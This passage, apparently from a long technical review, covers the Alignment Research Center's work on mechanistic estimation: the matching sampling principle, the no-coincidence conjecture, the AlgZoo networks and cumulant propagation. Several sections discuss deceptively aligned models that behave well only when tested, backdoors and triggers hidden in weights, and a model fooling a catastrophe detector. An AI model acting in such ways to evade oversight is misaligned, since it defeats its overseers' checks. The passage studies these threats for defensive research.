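Hilton's reply did not address this point, which came later in the exchange. The point fits the theorem about backdoors, where efficient defense is impossible only because the attacker may use any circuit. The critic mentioned rough symmetries and a separation between large-scale and small-scale behavior as properties that real networks might share, but did not show that these would hold in a deceptively aligned model or help to detect one. Until somebody finds an assumption that does both, ARC has some reason to keep its stricter standard.

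### Three accounts of where the value comes from

People who disagree about ARC's chances often have different kinds of success in mind. In the most ambitious version, heuristic arguments will let developers estimate the risk of catastrophe, recognize tampering, and train models to be safe. According to Matolcsi, researchers at ARC usually gave this a 10–20% chance. Matolcsi put it at about 0% and admitted this might sound overconfident. With so much at stake, any higher figure would have been a reason to stay at ARC.

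In 2026 Christiano gave ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. He thought it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. He gave less than even odds to the riskier bet, that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. He estimated that ARC's work over the next few years would lower the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent, for example from 20% to 19.6%. The figure is small partly because he saw ARC's approach as a backup in case existing methods break down before AI is superhuman in most areas, which he thought had only a 20–30% chance of happening. If ARC's approach was going to fail, he thought there was a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

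The ARC researcher who conceded the point about empirical regularities had a more limited goal, a theory of heuristic arguments good enough to apply convincingly to neural networks. The researcher thought such a theory would probably be useful for something, just as a complete understanding of a network's internals would be, and saw anomaly detection and low probability estimation as test cases that ARC could replace, so an objection to either is not fatal. The researcher gave no odds. Matolcsi agreed that the goal was exciting but pointed out that the theory would have to handle brute facts before it could apply to a wide range of networks.

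The least ambitious account of how the program could help is that ARC will produce something useful while pursuing its larger plan. Matolcsi saw a decent chance of this, and compared it to how interpretability researchers developed sparse autoencoders without a complete plan for alignment. Anomaly detection seemed the more likely source, since even an imperfect technique could be one safeguard among several. On this view, ARC deserves credit for having a larger plan, but people should judge its results by the same standards as other interpretability research.

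Matolcsi also described a result that would be a reason for more optimism. ARC had begun to study small networks trained on exact tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. These tasks involve no brute facts about the world, so a complete explanation of the networks should be possible. Explaining one network would be impressive, but the explanation might depend on tricks that work only for that network. If a single method explained several networks trained on different tasks, Matolcsi would be "extremely impressed and surprised" and would have some hope that it could extend to realistic models.

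## 2025: Beating random sampling becomes the measure of progress

At the start of 2025, ARC had several ideas about what a good explanation should look like but no way to tell when one was good enough. ARC could not use surprise accounting to score an explanation of a language model, and the list of formal properties had not led to a working estimator. Late that year, ARC's Eric Neyman described a new standard based on estimating a network's average output over random inputs. Running the network on a sample of inputs gives an estimate with a predictable margin of error. ARC aimed to be at least as accurate in the same computing time, without relying on a sample.

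The average output matters in ARC's setup because, if a catastrophe detector turns each output into a 1 or a 0, the average is the probability of catastrophe. Neyman also liked that researchers could check their success by experiment or proof. In *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a physicist who visited for two weeks recalled having struggled to turn the problem of eliciting latent knowledge into concrete experiments. Under the new goal, daily work meant arguing about combinatorics at a whiteboard.

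### The principle and a flaw in its first version

If we estimate a network's average output by averaging its outputs on N random inputs, the expected squared error is the variance of the outputs divided by N. For example, if the outputs are 0 and 1 equally often, the variance is 1/4, and 10,000 runs give a typical error of √(0.25/10,000) = 0.005. ARC writes N as 1/ε², so 10,000 runs correspond to ε = 0.01.

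The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that a mechanistic estimate can always do as well. Let M be a network architecture, θ its parameters and M_θ(x) its output on a string of random bits x. According to the first version, every architecture has an estimator G_M, and every θ has some advice π, at most a constant factor longer than θ, such that for every ε > 0:

1. G_M runs in time O(Time(M_θ)/ε²), about as long as 1/ε² runs of the network.
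2. (G_M(θ, π, ε) − E_x[M_θ(x)])² ≤ ε² Var_x[M_θ(x)], so its squared error is no larger than sampling's.
3. G_M is mechanistic.

The advice describes the network's structure, as a heuristic argument would. ARC wants it to be short so that a computer can learn it alongside the network. Using random bits as input is less restrictive than it looks, because M can include a generative model that turns them into, say, pictures of animals.

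The flaw is that the advice π is long enough to include the average output, which is a single number. The estimator could then copy that number from π, and nobody would learn anything about the network's structure.

Neyman's repair splits the input into a context c and a remainder x. The advice may depend on θ but not on c, and the estimator must find the average over x for a randomly chosen c. The error condition becomes

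E_c[(G_M(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]].

A 100-bit context gives about 10³⁰ different averages, far too many to list in π. To estimate a random one accurately, the estimator needs advice that is useful for the network in general.

The estimator has to be accurate for even the worst possible parameters, but only on average over contexts. Neyman thought accuracy on every context would be too much to ask, because c might encode an arbitrary computer program that M then runs on x. The drawback for safety is that one context in 10³⁰ has almost no effect on the average, so an estimator could satisfy the formula and still be completely wrong about the one context in which a model misbehaves.

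### Why matching sampling might be possible

Neyman considered a circuit with 100 input bits. A simple heuristic argument gives an average output of 0.5, but the true average is about 0.49, a gap too large to be chance. Someone could detect the gap with 10,000 samples, but a mechanistic estimator has to find what causes it.

Different gates might reuse the same inputs, and π can include this fact. Or the output might depend only on the first ten bits, with the circuit outputting 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The 49% has no deeper explanation, but if π includes the fact that only ten bits matter, the estimator can get the exact answer by trying all 1,024 combinations.

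If it has time for only 512 of them, it should treat the rest as evenly split. Its typical error is then about 0.011, compared with 0.022 for 512 random samples. The improvement isn't dramatic, which is why ARC aims only to match sampling in general. ARC expects a method that matches sampling on every network to beat it by a wide margin on highly structured networks, such as trained ones. That is a reasonable hope, but it doesn't follow from the principle. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano went further and described a "bold conjecture" that mechanistic estimates improve faster than the best empirical method on every problem.

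### Building the advice during training

Advice is of little use unless it can be found, so ARC also has a "train and explain" version of the principle, with two algorithms. The training algorithm T takes a random seed s, which determines the starting weights and the training data, and produces the parameters T(s). The explaining algorithm E takes the same seed and produces the advice E(s), and its running time is at most a constant multiple of T's. E can therefore follow every step of training and add to the advice as T adds structure to the network. The error condition is the same as before, except that it averages over seeds as well as contexts.

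If E takes as long as T, training takes twice as much compute. Neyman considered this a small sacrifice to avoid catastrophe. The earlier version is the special case in which both algorithms have unlimited time, so T can choose the worst parameters and E the most helpful advice.

The estimator doesn't have to verify the advice. Suppose T tries many random networks and keeps one whose average output is unusually high by luck. E has a record of this selection, but there may be no short way to demonstrate from the finished network that its average is unusual. The advice can then only state that it is, and the estimator has to use that statement unchecked. A version with verification might take |θ| times as much computing time, where |θ| is the number of parameters, and ARC doesn't expect that to be feasible. Relying on a record of training fits the theorem about backdoors, in which a backdoor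 could be hidden in the finished weights but detectable from how they were constructed. However, the accuracy guarantee holds only on average over training runs, so the estimator could miss a problem that arises in one run in a million.

Neyman also sketched a possible route to the full principle. It uses an architecture that treats θ as a computer program and runs it for up to a million steps. One estimator for this architecture would be enough, because any other network can be rewritten as a program. The first step is to find an estimator that needs no advice for programs that cannot be compressed efficiently. For any other program, the advice π would be a compressed version of it. This would work if every structure that could mislead the estimator also made the program compressible. Neyman did not know whether a computer could find the compressed version in the time available for training.

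### What "mechanistic" rules out

If G_M did not have to be mechanistic, the principle would be trivial, because G_M could be random sampling. The principle's content therefore depends on the meaning of "mechanistic," which ARC has not formally defined.

Neyman's main example is a network with n input bits and a simple heuristic argument that its average output is 0. The estimator tries 100 inputs, and the network returns 1 every time. Random sampling would give an estimate of 1. The mechanistic estimate is 100/2ⁿ (about 8 × 10⁻²⁹ for n = 100), because those results give no structural reason to change the estimate for the other inputs. If the network returns 1 on every input, ARC believes that a short explanation exists, but the estimator may not answer 1 until it receives that explanation.

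This looks perverse as a way to predict an ordinary program. It makes more sense for a model that behaves well whenever it might be under test, because its good behavior in tests is poor evidence of how it behaves otherwise.

Mike Winer of the Alignment Research Center gave a fuller account in 2026. The rule is never to assume that an object's unseen behavior resembles its observed behavior, whether the object is a single neuron, a whole model, or anything else. If two neurons are correlated on 100 samples, the estimator may not infer from this that they are correlated in general. It also may not build a very complicated object out of the model and sample that instead.

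A mechanistic estimator can use random samples. In Winer's example, each whole number has the value +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average value up to 2³⁰. Suppose we try 1,000 random numbers and their values add up to 40. Sampling gives an average of 40/1,000 = 0.04. A mechanistic estimator can use the same 1,000 numbers, but it presumes that the untried values average 0 and are unrelated to the tried ones, so it divides 40 by 2³⁰ and gets about 0.00000004. The true average is very close to 0, so the presumption of independence works well here. Where it fails, ARC expects there to be an argument that explains the failure and corrects the estimate.

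Hilton has presented the matching sampling principle as a possible formal definition of mechanistic interpretability, tied to practical value. While "mechanistic" remains informal, the principle can't fully serve as a definition, and nobody can prove or refute it in general. As with anomaly detection, ARC could answer any apparent counterexample by saying that the right argument had not yet been found, and a critic could object that a successful estimator was really a form of sampling.

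This vagueness matters less for individual results. Researchers can measure or prove a particular algorithm's accuracy and running time, and while the algorithm is simple, they can see whether it extrapolates from samples. Neyman thought ARC's views about what counts as mechanistic were firm enough to guide its research. The vagueness will matter more if the advice is a trillion learned numbers that no person can read, because those numbers might contain the equivalent of a stored sample.

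### Surprises without a reason

An estimator that doesn't extrapolate will fail on any network that behaves in a surprising way for no reason. ARC believed that networks don't behave this way, and in February 2025 *A computational no coincidence principle* turned that belief into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, which never give the same output for two different inputs. The circuits have 3n input bits and 3n output bits, and the surprising property P is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

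For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and each has roughly a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros. A typical circuit should therefore have about 1,024 such inputs. If the circuit behaved like a random function, the chance of having none would be about e⁻¹⁰²⁴, or 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. The computational no-coincidence conjecture is that some polynomial-time algorithm V can check explanations of P. Every circuit with property P must have polynomial-length advice that makes V accept it, and for 99% of random circuits, no advice may make V accept.

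If the 99% were 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which would mean, roughly, that every puzzle without a solution has a short proof that it has none. ARC doesn't believe that NP = coNP. The 99% version is much easier to satisfy because V only has to detect that a circuit is unusual in a way that might lead to P. In the discussion of *A computational no coincidence principle*, ARC researchers reported that small circuits with property P had an obvious structure that explained it. They also acknowledged that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false.

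The conjecture is still open. Refuting it would prove that NP ≠ coNP, and therefore that P ≠ NP, and nobody has proved either. Proving it may be impossible even if it is true. ARC suspects that the standard axioms of mathematics can't rule out a circuit that has the property by chance. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) shows that, with one further assumption, the conjecture implies stronger versions of itself.

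The circuits in the conjecture are still very different from neural networks. John Dunbar and Scott Aaronson took a step towards closing this gap in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*. They showed that a wide, deep network with random weights gives nearly independent outputs for different inputs exactly when its activation function, the rule each neuron applies to its incoming signal, is nonlinear and averages to zero on bell-curve inputs. The common ReLU function, which replaces negative signals with 0, doesn't qualify unless one subtracts about 0.4 from its output. For networks that do qualify, they proposed a new surprising property, that no input in a given set produces an output whose entries are all negative. They took no position on whether the conjecture is true, but wrote that if it is false, circuits that nobody can explain may be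 common, and we should expect to find them inside AI models.

### The first solved case

ARC started with random objects, which are easier because they have no learned structure for the advice to describe. Its first success concerned half-spaces. Each of k random vectors v₁, …, v_k in n dimensions defines a half-space, the set of vectors that make an angle of at most 90 degrees with it. The problem is to estimate the probability that another random vector x lies in all k half-spaces. This is also the probability that k neurons in a one-layer network with random weights are all active at once.

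Each condition holds half the time, and the probability that all k hold is 1/2ᵏ on average over all choices of the vectors. For a particular choice, the probability depends on the angles between the vectors. Two vectors at a right angle give 1/4, while two vectors 60 degrees apart give 1/3 because their half-spaces overlap more.

ARC's method handles one half-space at a time. Let h_t(x) be 1 if x lies in half-space t and 0 otherwise. The product h₁(x)h₂(x)…h_k(x) is then 1 exactly when x lies in all k half-spaces.

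1. Start with the constant function 1.
2. Multiply it by h₁ and replace the result with the closest polynomial of degree at most d.
3. Multiply that polynomial by h₂, find the closest polynomial again, and continue up to h_k.
4. Calculate the exact average of the last polynomial.

The degree d is the largest whole number for which nᵈ ≤ 1/ε². In 100 dimensions, with a budget equal to 10,000 samples, d is 2.

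The case of two vectors 60 degrees apart shows how this works, even with d = 1. Let the coordinates of x follow independent bell curves, and let z be the dot product of x with v₁, scaled to have variance 1. The closest straight-line approximation to h₁ is about 0.5 + 0.4z. The average of h₂ is 0.5, and the average of z × h₂ is about 0.4 × cos 60° = 0.2. The estimate is therefore

0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.33,

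close to the true value of 1/3, and the calculation never draws an x. In 100 dimensions, two random vectors are usually nearly at right angles, with a cosine of around 0.1. The same straight-line method is then wrong by only about 0.00003, while 10,000 samples would typically be wrong by about 0.004.

Finding each polynomial by ordinary regression is slow. It takes time proportional to 1/ε⁴, which is about 100 million steps where sampling would use 10,000 runs. ARC avoided this by writing the polynomials in terms of Hermite polynomials, which are uncorrelated with one another on bell-curve inputs. This reduced the running time to O(k(log 1/ε)²/ε²), compared with O(kn/ε²) for sampling, so the method is slower than sampling only at extremely high precision.

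According to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (2026), the method matches or beats sampling up to logarithmic factors. ARC has extended it to several other random products. Its accuracy is guaranteed only on average over random vectors. ARC had no general solution for vectors drawn from a bell curve with arbitrary correlations, or for vectors chosen by a learning algorithm, and wasn't sure whether learned vectors would require advice. The first solved case thus avoids advice, training and worst-case parameters, the hardest parts of the principle. By late 2025, ARC also had a method for random networks with several layers and partial results for two-layer networks with a trained second layer.

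### How useful a match would be

Developers can already estimate a network's average accuracy by sampling, so a method that only matches sampling has little value on its own. A method that clearly beat sampling on a trained network would be useful immediately, even without a full theory of heuristic arguments. The physicist who visited ARC compared this to building bridges, where engineers calculate the risk of collapse from physical causes instead of waiting to see how often bridges fail. ARC would like to justify a failure probability such as 10⁻³⁰ for an AI model in the same way.

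The formal principle doesn't require estimators to be accurate enough to detect rare catastrophes. Suppose the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸ and the budget is a million runs. The squared-error condition allows an error of up to 10⁻¹², so an estimator that always returned 0 would pass, as would one whose estimate was a million times too high. In this respect the benchmark is less demanding than Wu and Hilton's experiment on rare outputs, where the loss depended on the ratio between the estimate and the truth. To detect rare catastrophes, ARC needs estimators that far outperform sampling, and it is relying on the structure of trained networks to make that possible.

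The new target is also further from the problem of the diamond in the vault. Neyman pointed out that a model smarter than the catastrophe detector might fool it, and the matching sampling principle doesn't address this. ARC still planned to address it with anomaly detection, which would require the method it had been unable to build since 2022. It would train the model to avoid both detected catastrophes and outputs that the detector had passed for an unusual reason.

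The benchmark is a better fit for deceptive alignment, since a mechanistic estimator may not treat good behavior in tests as evidence about untested inputs. But an estimator can be compared with sampling only where sampling is possible. The benchmark offers little help with the RSA-2048 trigger because, as Neyman noted, training against the trigger would require input distributions that nobody can feasibly sample from.

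## 2025–2026: First attempts on trained networks

ARC studies networks with random weights mainly because training starts from them. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the plan to a proof by induction, which establishes a first case and then a way of getting from each case to the next. (MLPs, or multilayer perceptrons, are plain networks in which every neuron in one layer feeds into every neuron in the next.) Random networks are part of the first case, and trained networks are the inductive step. The program's relevance to safety depends on the inductive step, because a random network has learned nothing and its behavior is not a concern. ARC has tried this step on tiny, fully trained networks and on a very wide network in which training changes only one layer.

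### A collection of tiny networks

In January 2026, ARC released AlgZoo, a collection of networks that have each learned one of four simple algorithmic tasks. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters. Some are transformers, and others are recurrent neural networks (RNNs), which read a sequence one item at a time and update a short list of numbers, the hidden state, after each item. ARC has spent by far the most time on the task of finding the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. For the sequence 0.3, 1.9, −0.4, 1.2, the answer is the fourth position.

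The networks for this task are RNNs with d hidden neurons that read n numbers. The hidden state h starts at 0, and for each number xₜ the network calculates

hₜ₊₁ = ReLU(A hₜ + b xₜ),

where A is a d × d table of weights and b is a list of d weights. After the last number, an n × d table C turns the hidden state into a score for each position, and the highest score is the network's answer. That makes d² + d + nd parameters in all. ARC tried to explain why three of these networks are so accurate when the inputs are independent draws from a bell curve.

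| Hidden neurons | Sequence length | Parameters | Accuracy | How far ARC's explanation got |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | About 1 error in 13,000 | Complete |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | More or less complete |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | Covers 5 of the 16 neurons |

### Ten parameters, explained

With only two numbers, the second-largest is simply the smaller one. ARC's analysis of the trained network also showed how to build a perfect version by hand, and the perfect version is easier to follow. Call its two hidden neurons P and Q. After the first number x₀, P holds x₀ if it is positive, Q holds −x₀ if x₀ is negative, and the other neuron is 0. The difference P − Q is therefore always x₀. When the second number x₁ arrives, the neurons become

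P = ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and Q = ReLU(x₀ − x₁).

The score for the first position is P − Q, and the score for the second is Q − P. If the numbers are 3 and 5, then P = 2 and Q = 0, the scores are 2 and −2, and the network correctly picks the first position.

The trained network works in nearly the same way, but its weights aren't perfectly balanced. If we plot the two inputs as a point in a plane, the plane divides into six wedges that meet at the origin. Within each wedge, the second position's score minus the first's is

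a₀x₀ − a₁x₁,

where a₀ and a₁ are positive numbers that depend on the wedge. This difference should be positive when x₀ is larger and negative when x₁ is larger. In four of the wedges only one neuron is active, and comparing a₀ with a₁ is enough to prove that the answer is always right. The other two wedges contain the line x₀ = x₁. There both neurons are active, and the answer is reliable only if a₀ and a₁ are almost equal.

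In the trained network they agree to within about 1 part in 2,048. Suppose a₀ is larger than a₁ by that much, and the inputs are 1 and 1.0003. The difference comes out slightly positive, so the network picks the second position although the first number is smaller. Errors like this occur only in a thin sliver next to the line x₀ = x₁, with an angle of about 1/4,096 of a radian in each of the two wedges. All directions in the plane are equally likely, and a full circle is 2π radians, so the error rate is about

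(2 × 1/4,096) / 2π ≈ 1/13,000,

very close to the measured rate.

This takes a handful of arithmetic operations. A sample of 13,000 random inputs would contain one error on average and have a 37% chance of containing none. Measuring the error rate to within 10% by sampling would take over a million runs. The explanation also identifies where the network fails, which is on inputs where the two numbers are almost the same. This is a very small example of what ARC wants to do for dangerous models, which is to predict a rare failure from the weights without having to find an instance of it.

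The explanation also does well under surprise accounting. ARC counted 14 bits for checking the signs of the ten weights and the sizes of four of them, 4 bits for the comparisons in the four easy wedges, and 22 bits for the two near-equalities, for a total of 40. Training probably had to bring a₀ and a₁ into balance to make the network this accurate, so ARC considered it plausible that 40 bits matches the amount of optimization that went into the network, which is ARC's standard for a full understanding.

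### Where the explanations stopped

Checking every region separately works for a ten-parameter network, but the number of regions grows exponentially as the network takes more steps. For the 32-parameter network, ARC reduced the work by using approximate symmetries among the weights. The resulting estimate was about as efficient as sampling. ARC was less sure than before that it fully understood the network, but it again learned enough to build a better one by hand, with 99.99% accuracy.

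For the 432-parameter network, ARC looked for neurons with recognizable functions. Neurons 2 and 4 together track the largest number so far. Neuron 2 holds the maximum of everything before the latest number (or 0 if nothing positive has appeared), and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds it. If the sequence begins 3, 5, 4, their values go from (0, 3) to (3, 2) to (5, 0). Neuron 7 holds how far the latest number falls short of the maximum. Neurons 6 and 1 do the same but leave out one earlier number from the maximum. This is useful because the maximum of a sequence without its largest number is the second-largest number. ARC extended this idea to build by hand a network with 22 hidden neurons that reaches 99%.

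The trained network has only 16 hidden neurons, and most of the other 11 have too many strong connections for ARC to analyze them this way. ARC could not match most of them to neurons in the handmade network. It had also ignored the small errors in its descriptions, which matter more for the more complex neurons. Above all, it had no way to use these descriptions to estimate the network's accuracy.

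ARC therefore issued a challenge to estimate this network's accuracy mechanistically, with an error no larger than sampling's for the same amount of computation. One run of the network takes roughly 3,000 multiplications, so sampling 100 runs takes about 300,000 and gives the accuracy to within about 2 percentage points. With 30 million multiplications, the typical error falls to 0.2 points. ARC said that matching sampling on most of AlgZoo's larger networks would be a major research breakthrough.

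Two people took up the challenge in the discussion of ARC's post. One found a simple formula that accounts for about 99% of the variation in four neurons, using the largest and second-largest numbers so far and how long ago the largest appeared. The other, Martin Keane, found that the network makes no errors with all inputs except the two largest set to zero. Keane described a hidden state that moves along a spiral as the sequence goes on, so that its angle encodes a position, with a smaller correction for which of the two largest numbers came first.

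Keane was asked whether this could be turned into a mechanistic estimate of the accuracy, and worked out which neurons are active at each step for each pair of positions. Once that pattern is fixed, the rest of the calculation is linear, and many steps can be combined into one. This looks promising, but Keane did not produce an estimate. Both people also learned much of what they found by watching the network run, whereas a mechanistic estimate has to derive such patterns from the weights.

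### AlgZoo as a test for other methods

Researchers had set one another puzzles about small networks before. In Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles*, the goal is to reverse-engineer the algorithm a network has learned for a task such as counting the different symbols in a sequence. It can be hard to tell when someone has solved such a puzzle. In *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges*, the solvers put an asterisk next to "solved". They had worked out how a network labeled its inputs but not the labeling rule its creator had trained it on. They argued that the network had never learned that rule.

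AlgZoo replaces this judgment with a number. An estimate for one network could be right by luck, so ARC suggests adding noise to the weights and averaging the squared error over many altered copies. Training new networks from different random starting points is a better test but takes more compute. AlgZoo includes five more networks with the same architecture as the 432-parameter one.

AlgZoo is useful on its own mostly because of this scoring system, which any interpretability researcher can use without accepting ARC's views about explanation. The networks are also small enough to study on an ordinary computer. However, partial understanding doesn't count toward the score. Keane's account might help somebody edit the network or predict which sequences it will get wrong, but it scores nothing until someone can derive an accuracy figure from it.

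ARC argues that anyone who hopes to understand a language model fully should first be able to understand the AlgZoo networks, because language models can easily perform the same tasks. The argument is convincing for full understanding, but many researchers want less, such as a way to tell whether a model is lying, and they might succeed without ever explaining the 432-parameter network. AlgZoo also contains no examples of hidden misbehavior, so researchers can use it to test whether a method explains a network's competence, but not whether the method would catch deceptive alignment.

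### Training only the second layer

AlgZoo makes the problem easier by shrinking the network. In late 2025 the Alignment Research Center described another simplification, which keeps the network large but limits what training can change. The network has one very wide hidden layer whose incoming weights are random and fixed. Training adjusts only the second-layer weights, v, which combine the hidden neurons into a single number f(x). A final activation function turns f(x) into the output.

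ARC split the task into two parts. The first was to find an estimator that, given suitable advice, matches sampling for every possible v, on average over the random first layer. The second was to find an algorithm that produces that advice from the full record of training, in time proportional to the record's length.

ARC's method for random networks tracks cumulants (averages, variances, covariances and similar statistics for three or more quantities) and drops the high-order ones. This is usually safe with random weights because the many small contributions to a high-order term mostly cancel. A million contributions of equal size but random sign add up to about a thousand times the size of one. But if v makes all the signs agree, they add up to a million times that size, and the dropped term may be the largest.

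For example, suppose one choice of v makes f(x) equal to the first input, x₁, and another makes it very close to x₁x₂x₃. If the inputs are independent standard Gaussians, f(x) has mean 0, variance 1 and third cumulant 0 in both cases. Yet if the final activation function is a ReLU, the average output is about 0.40 in the first case and 0.25 in the second. A method that stops at third order would give 0.40 for both, since the two cases first differ at fourth order.

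ARC's solution was to put a description of f in the advice. It approximates f by a polynomial in the inputs and writes that in terms of Hermite polynomials, as in the half-space problem. The coefficients of degree d form a table with d dimensions. For x₁x₂x₃, the only nonzero entries are those for inputs 1, 2 and 3 together in the degree-3 table. With 100 inputs, the degree-3 table has a million entries, but ARC found that the advice has room for all the tables needed as long as the hidden layer has more neurons than the computing budget has samples. ARC also believed that a computer could learn the tables alongside training.

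The estimator still has to calculate the cumulants of f from the tables, a step ARC had not solved. Each cumulant is an infinite sum whose terms come from multiplying tables in different arrangements. The budget is large enough to approximate this sum by brute force if the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input. For a layer that is only large, the estimator needs a faster way to calculate the terms and must identify early which ones are too small to matter. Neyman was also unsure whether the finished method would be slower than sampling in practice, because it is so complicated, or faster, because real weights are seldom as bad as the worst case.

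Even a complete solution would cover little of what training does. A researcher involved in the work pointed out in the discussion of *ARC progress update* that this infinite sum applies only to networks with one hidden layer. Because the first layer never changes, the network can only recombine the random features it started with, whereas much of the difficulty of explaining real networks comes from features they have learned.

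### Estimators that don't survive training

ARC has also tried training a network with a mechanistic estimate. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) trained a "student" network with layers 8 neurons wide to imitate a random "teacher" network with layers 16 neurons wide. They estimated the average difference between the networks' outputs from the weights and trained the student to reduce that estimate, whereas ordinary training would measure the difference on sample inputs. The student learned well, but slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training using a similar amount of computation. This may be because the estimator has good guarantees only for random networks, and the student becomes less random as it learns.

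Wu and colleagues suggested treating trained weights as the sum of a structured part, which training selected, and a random part that existing methods could handle. Winer of the Alignment Research Center described a related idea, in which very unusual weights become typical once one finds the right distribution to draw them from. His example was AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed determine all of its weights, so a short program can describe them completely. But running that program means repeating the training. The advice might therefore be a series of programs, each longer than the last but quicker to run.

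Winer called many of these thoughts half-baked and said that ARC did not yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this kind. Winer also said that a good toy example would be a major advance and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag". ARC's blog lists no posts about AlgZoo or the two-layer problem between the release of AlgZoo and Winer's overview. The largest trained network that ARC has reported more or less explaining has 32 parameters. People worked out that explanation by hand, but ARC's plan requires an algorithm that can find such explanations.

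## 2026: Estimates for random networks that beat sampling

ARC has done much better with untrained networks. In May 2026, Wu and colleagues published an algorithm that estimates the average output of a network with random weights. For wide enough networks, it is more accurate than random sampling with the same amount of computation. This is the program's strongest quantitative result so far, and ARC's Mike Winer has called it one of the "crown jewels" of the approach.

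The networks are MLPs with n inputs, n outputs and L hidden layers of n neurons each. Each weight is drawn independently from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2/n, a standard initialization for ReLU networks. The inputs are independent standard Gaussians. The algorithm receives the weights of one particular network and estimates that network's average output over all inputs. Most theory about random networks instead fixes the input and averages over all possible weights. Here that average is 0, because the final weights are as likely to be negative as positive, so it gives no information about any particular network.

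### Describing a layer with cumulants

The algorithm is a form of cumulant propagation, which ARC introduced in 2022. The first-order cumulants are the means, the second-order ones are the variances and covariances, and a third-order cumulant is the average product of three deviations from the mean:

κ(X, Y, Z) = E[(X − μ_X)(Y − μ_Y)(Z − μ_Z)].

A third-order cumulant can reveal a relationship that covariances miss. Suppose X and Y are independent coin tosses worth +1 or −1, and Z = XY. Every pair has covariance 0, but the product XYZ is always 1, so the third-order cumulant is 1. If X, Y and Z are all the same quantity, the cumulant measures how lopsided its distribution is. A fourth-order cumulant is the average product of four deviations minus the average that a Gaussian with the same covariances would give. Higher-order cumulants likewise subtract what the lower-order ones account for.

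In a Gaussian distribution, every cumulant above the second order is 0. A neuron in a wide random network adds up many small contributions, so its input is nearly Gaussian and its higher-order cumulants are small. In a network of width n, the covariance between two different neurons is typically of the order of 1/√n, and the third-order cumulant of three different neurons is of the order of 1/n. At width 256, these are about 0.06 and 0.004. An estimator can therefore drop the higher orders and lose little accuracy.

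### One neuron, worked through

The algorithm starts with the cumulants of the input and works through the network, alternating between a layer of weights and a layer of activation functions.

Suppose a neuron receives z = a − b, where a has mean 2, b has mean 1, both have variance 1, and their covariance is 0.5. Then z has a mean of exactly 2 − 1 = 1 and a variance of exactly 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 1.

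The neuron then applies a ReLU. The algorithm treats z as Gaussian, in which case the average of ReLU(z) is

μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of z, φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point, and Φ is the area to the left of that point. For this neuron the average is 1 × 0.841 + 1 × 0.242 = 1.083. Applying the ReLU to the mean would have given 1, because it ignores the negative values that the ReLU raises to 0. A similar formula gives a variance of 0.751.

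To find the covariance between two neurons' outputs, the algorithm multiplies the covariance of their incoming signals by both neurons' probabilities of being active. Suppose a second neuron's signal also has mean 1 and variance 1, and its covariance with z is 0.1. After the ReLUs, the covariance is about 0.1 × 0.841 × 0.841 = 0.071. This is the first term of an infinite series, but the next term is only 0.0003, and the later terms matter even less in a wider network.

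The shortcut fails when both signals are the same. The covariance of z with itself is its variance, 1, so the first term gives 0.708 where the correct value is 0.751. Making the network wider doesn't reduce this error. Wu and colleagues therefore use a separate calculation for any cumulant in which a neuron appears more than once. When the highest order they track is odd, they also keep one number that summarizes the next order. Without these refinements, the error stopped shrinking as the networks got wider, and the method did worse than sampling.

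ARC says it discovered such details only because it had set out to beat sampling. This is good evidence for choosing a nearer target, since cumulant propagation had existed for years without those details.

A more accurate version also uses third-order cumulants to correct the Gaussian approximation. For the neuron above, the correction to the average is −0.040 times the third cumulant of z. If that cumulant is 0.5, the average falls from 1.083 to 1.063. The algorithm repeats these steps at every layer without running any input through the network, and its estimate is the list of means it computes at the output.

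### Keeping the third order affordable

A layer of n neurons has a table of n³ third-order cumulants, or about 17 million at width 256. Passing the whole table through a layer of weights takes on the order of n⁴ operations, more than any other step.

The factorized version of the algorithm never writes out the table. It stores the table as a sum of simpler ones, each essentially of the form

T(i, j, k) = a(i) × b(j) × c(k).

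At width 256, three lists of 256 numbers specify a simple table. To apply the weights, the algorithm multiplies each list by them without assembling the table. This is possible because the input has no third-order cumulants, and the activation functions create them mostly by combining covariances in ways that can be written in this simple form.

Each layer adds 6n simple tables to the sum, so their number stays proportional to n and the computation falls from order n⁴ to order n³ operations. The estimate doesn't change. But because the tables accumulate from layer to layer, the number of operations grows with the square of the depth. To leading order, the plain version takes (7/3)n⁴L operations and the factorized one takes 30n³L². At width 256 with four hidden layers, the factorized version takes about a fifth as many operations, but in a deep enough network it is slower.

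### What the theorem guarantees

If the algorithm tracks cumulants up to order K, its mean squared error is on the order of 1/nᴷ, where n is the network's width. The table shows how the amount of computation then grows with n, ignoring constants.

| Highest order tracked | Squared error | Plain version | Factorized version | Sampling, for the same error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/n | n² | same | n³ |
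| 2 | 1/n² | n³ | same | n⁴ |
| 3 | 1/n³ | n⁴ | n³ | n⁵ |
| 4 | 1/n⁴ | n⁵ | n⁴ | n⁶ |

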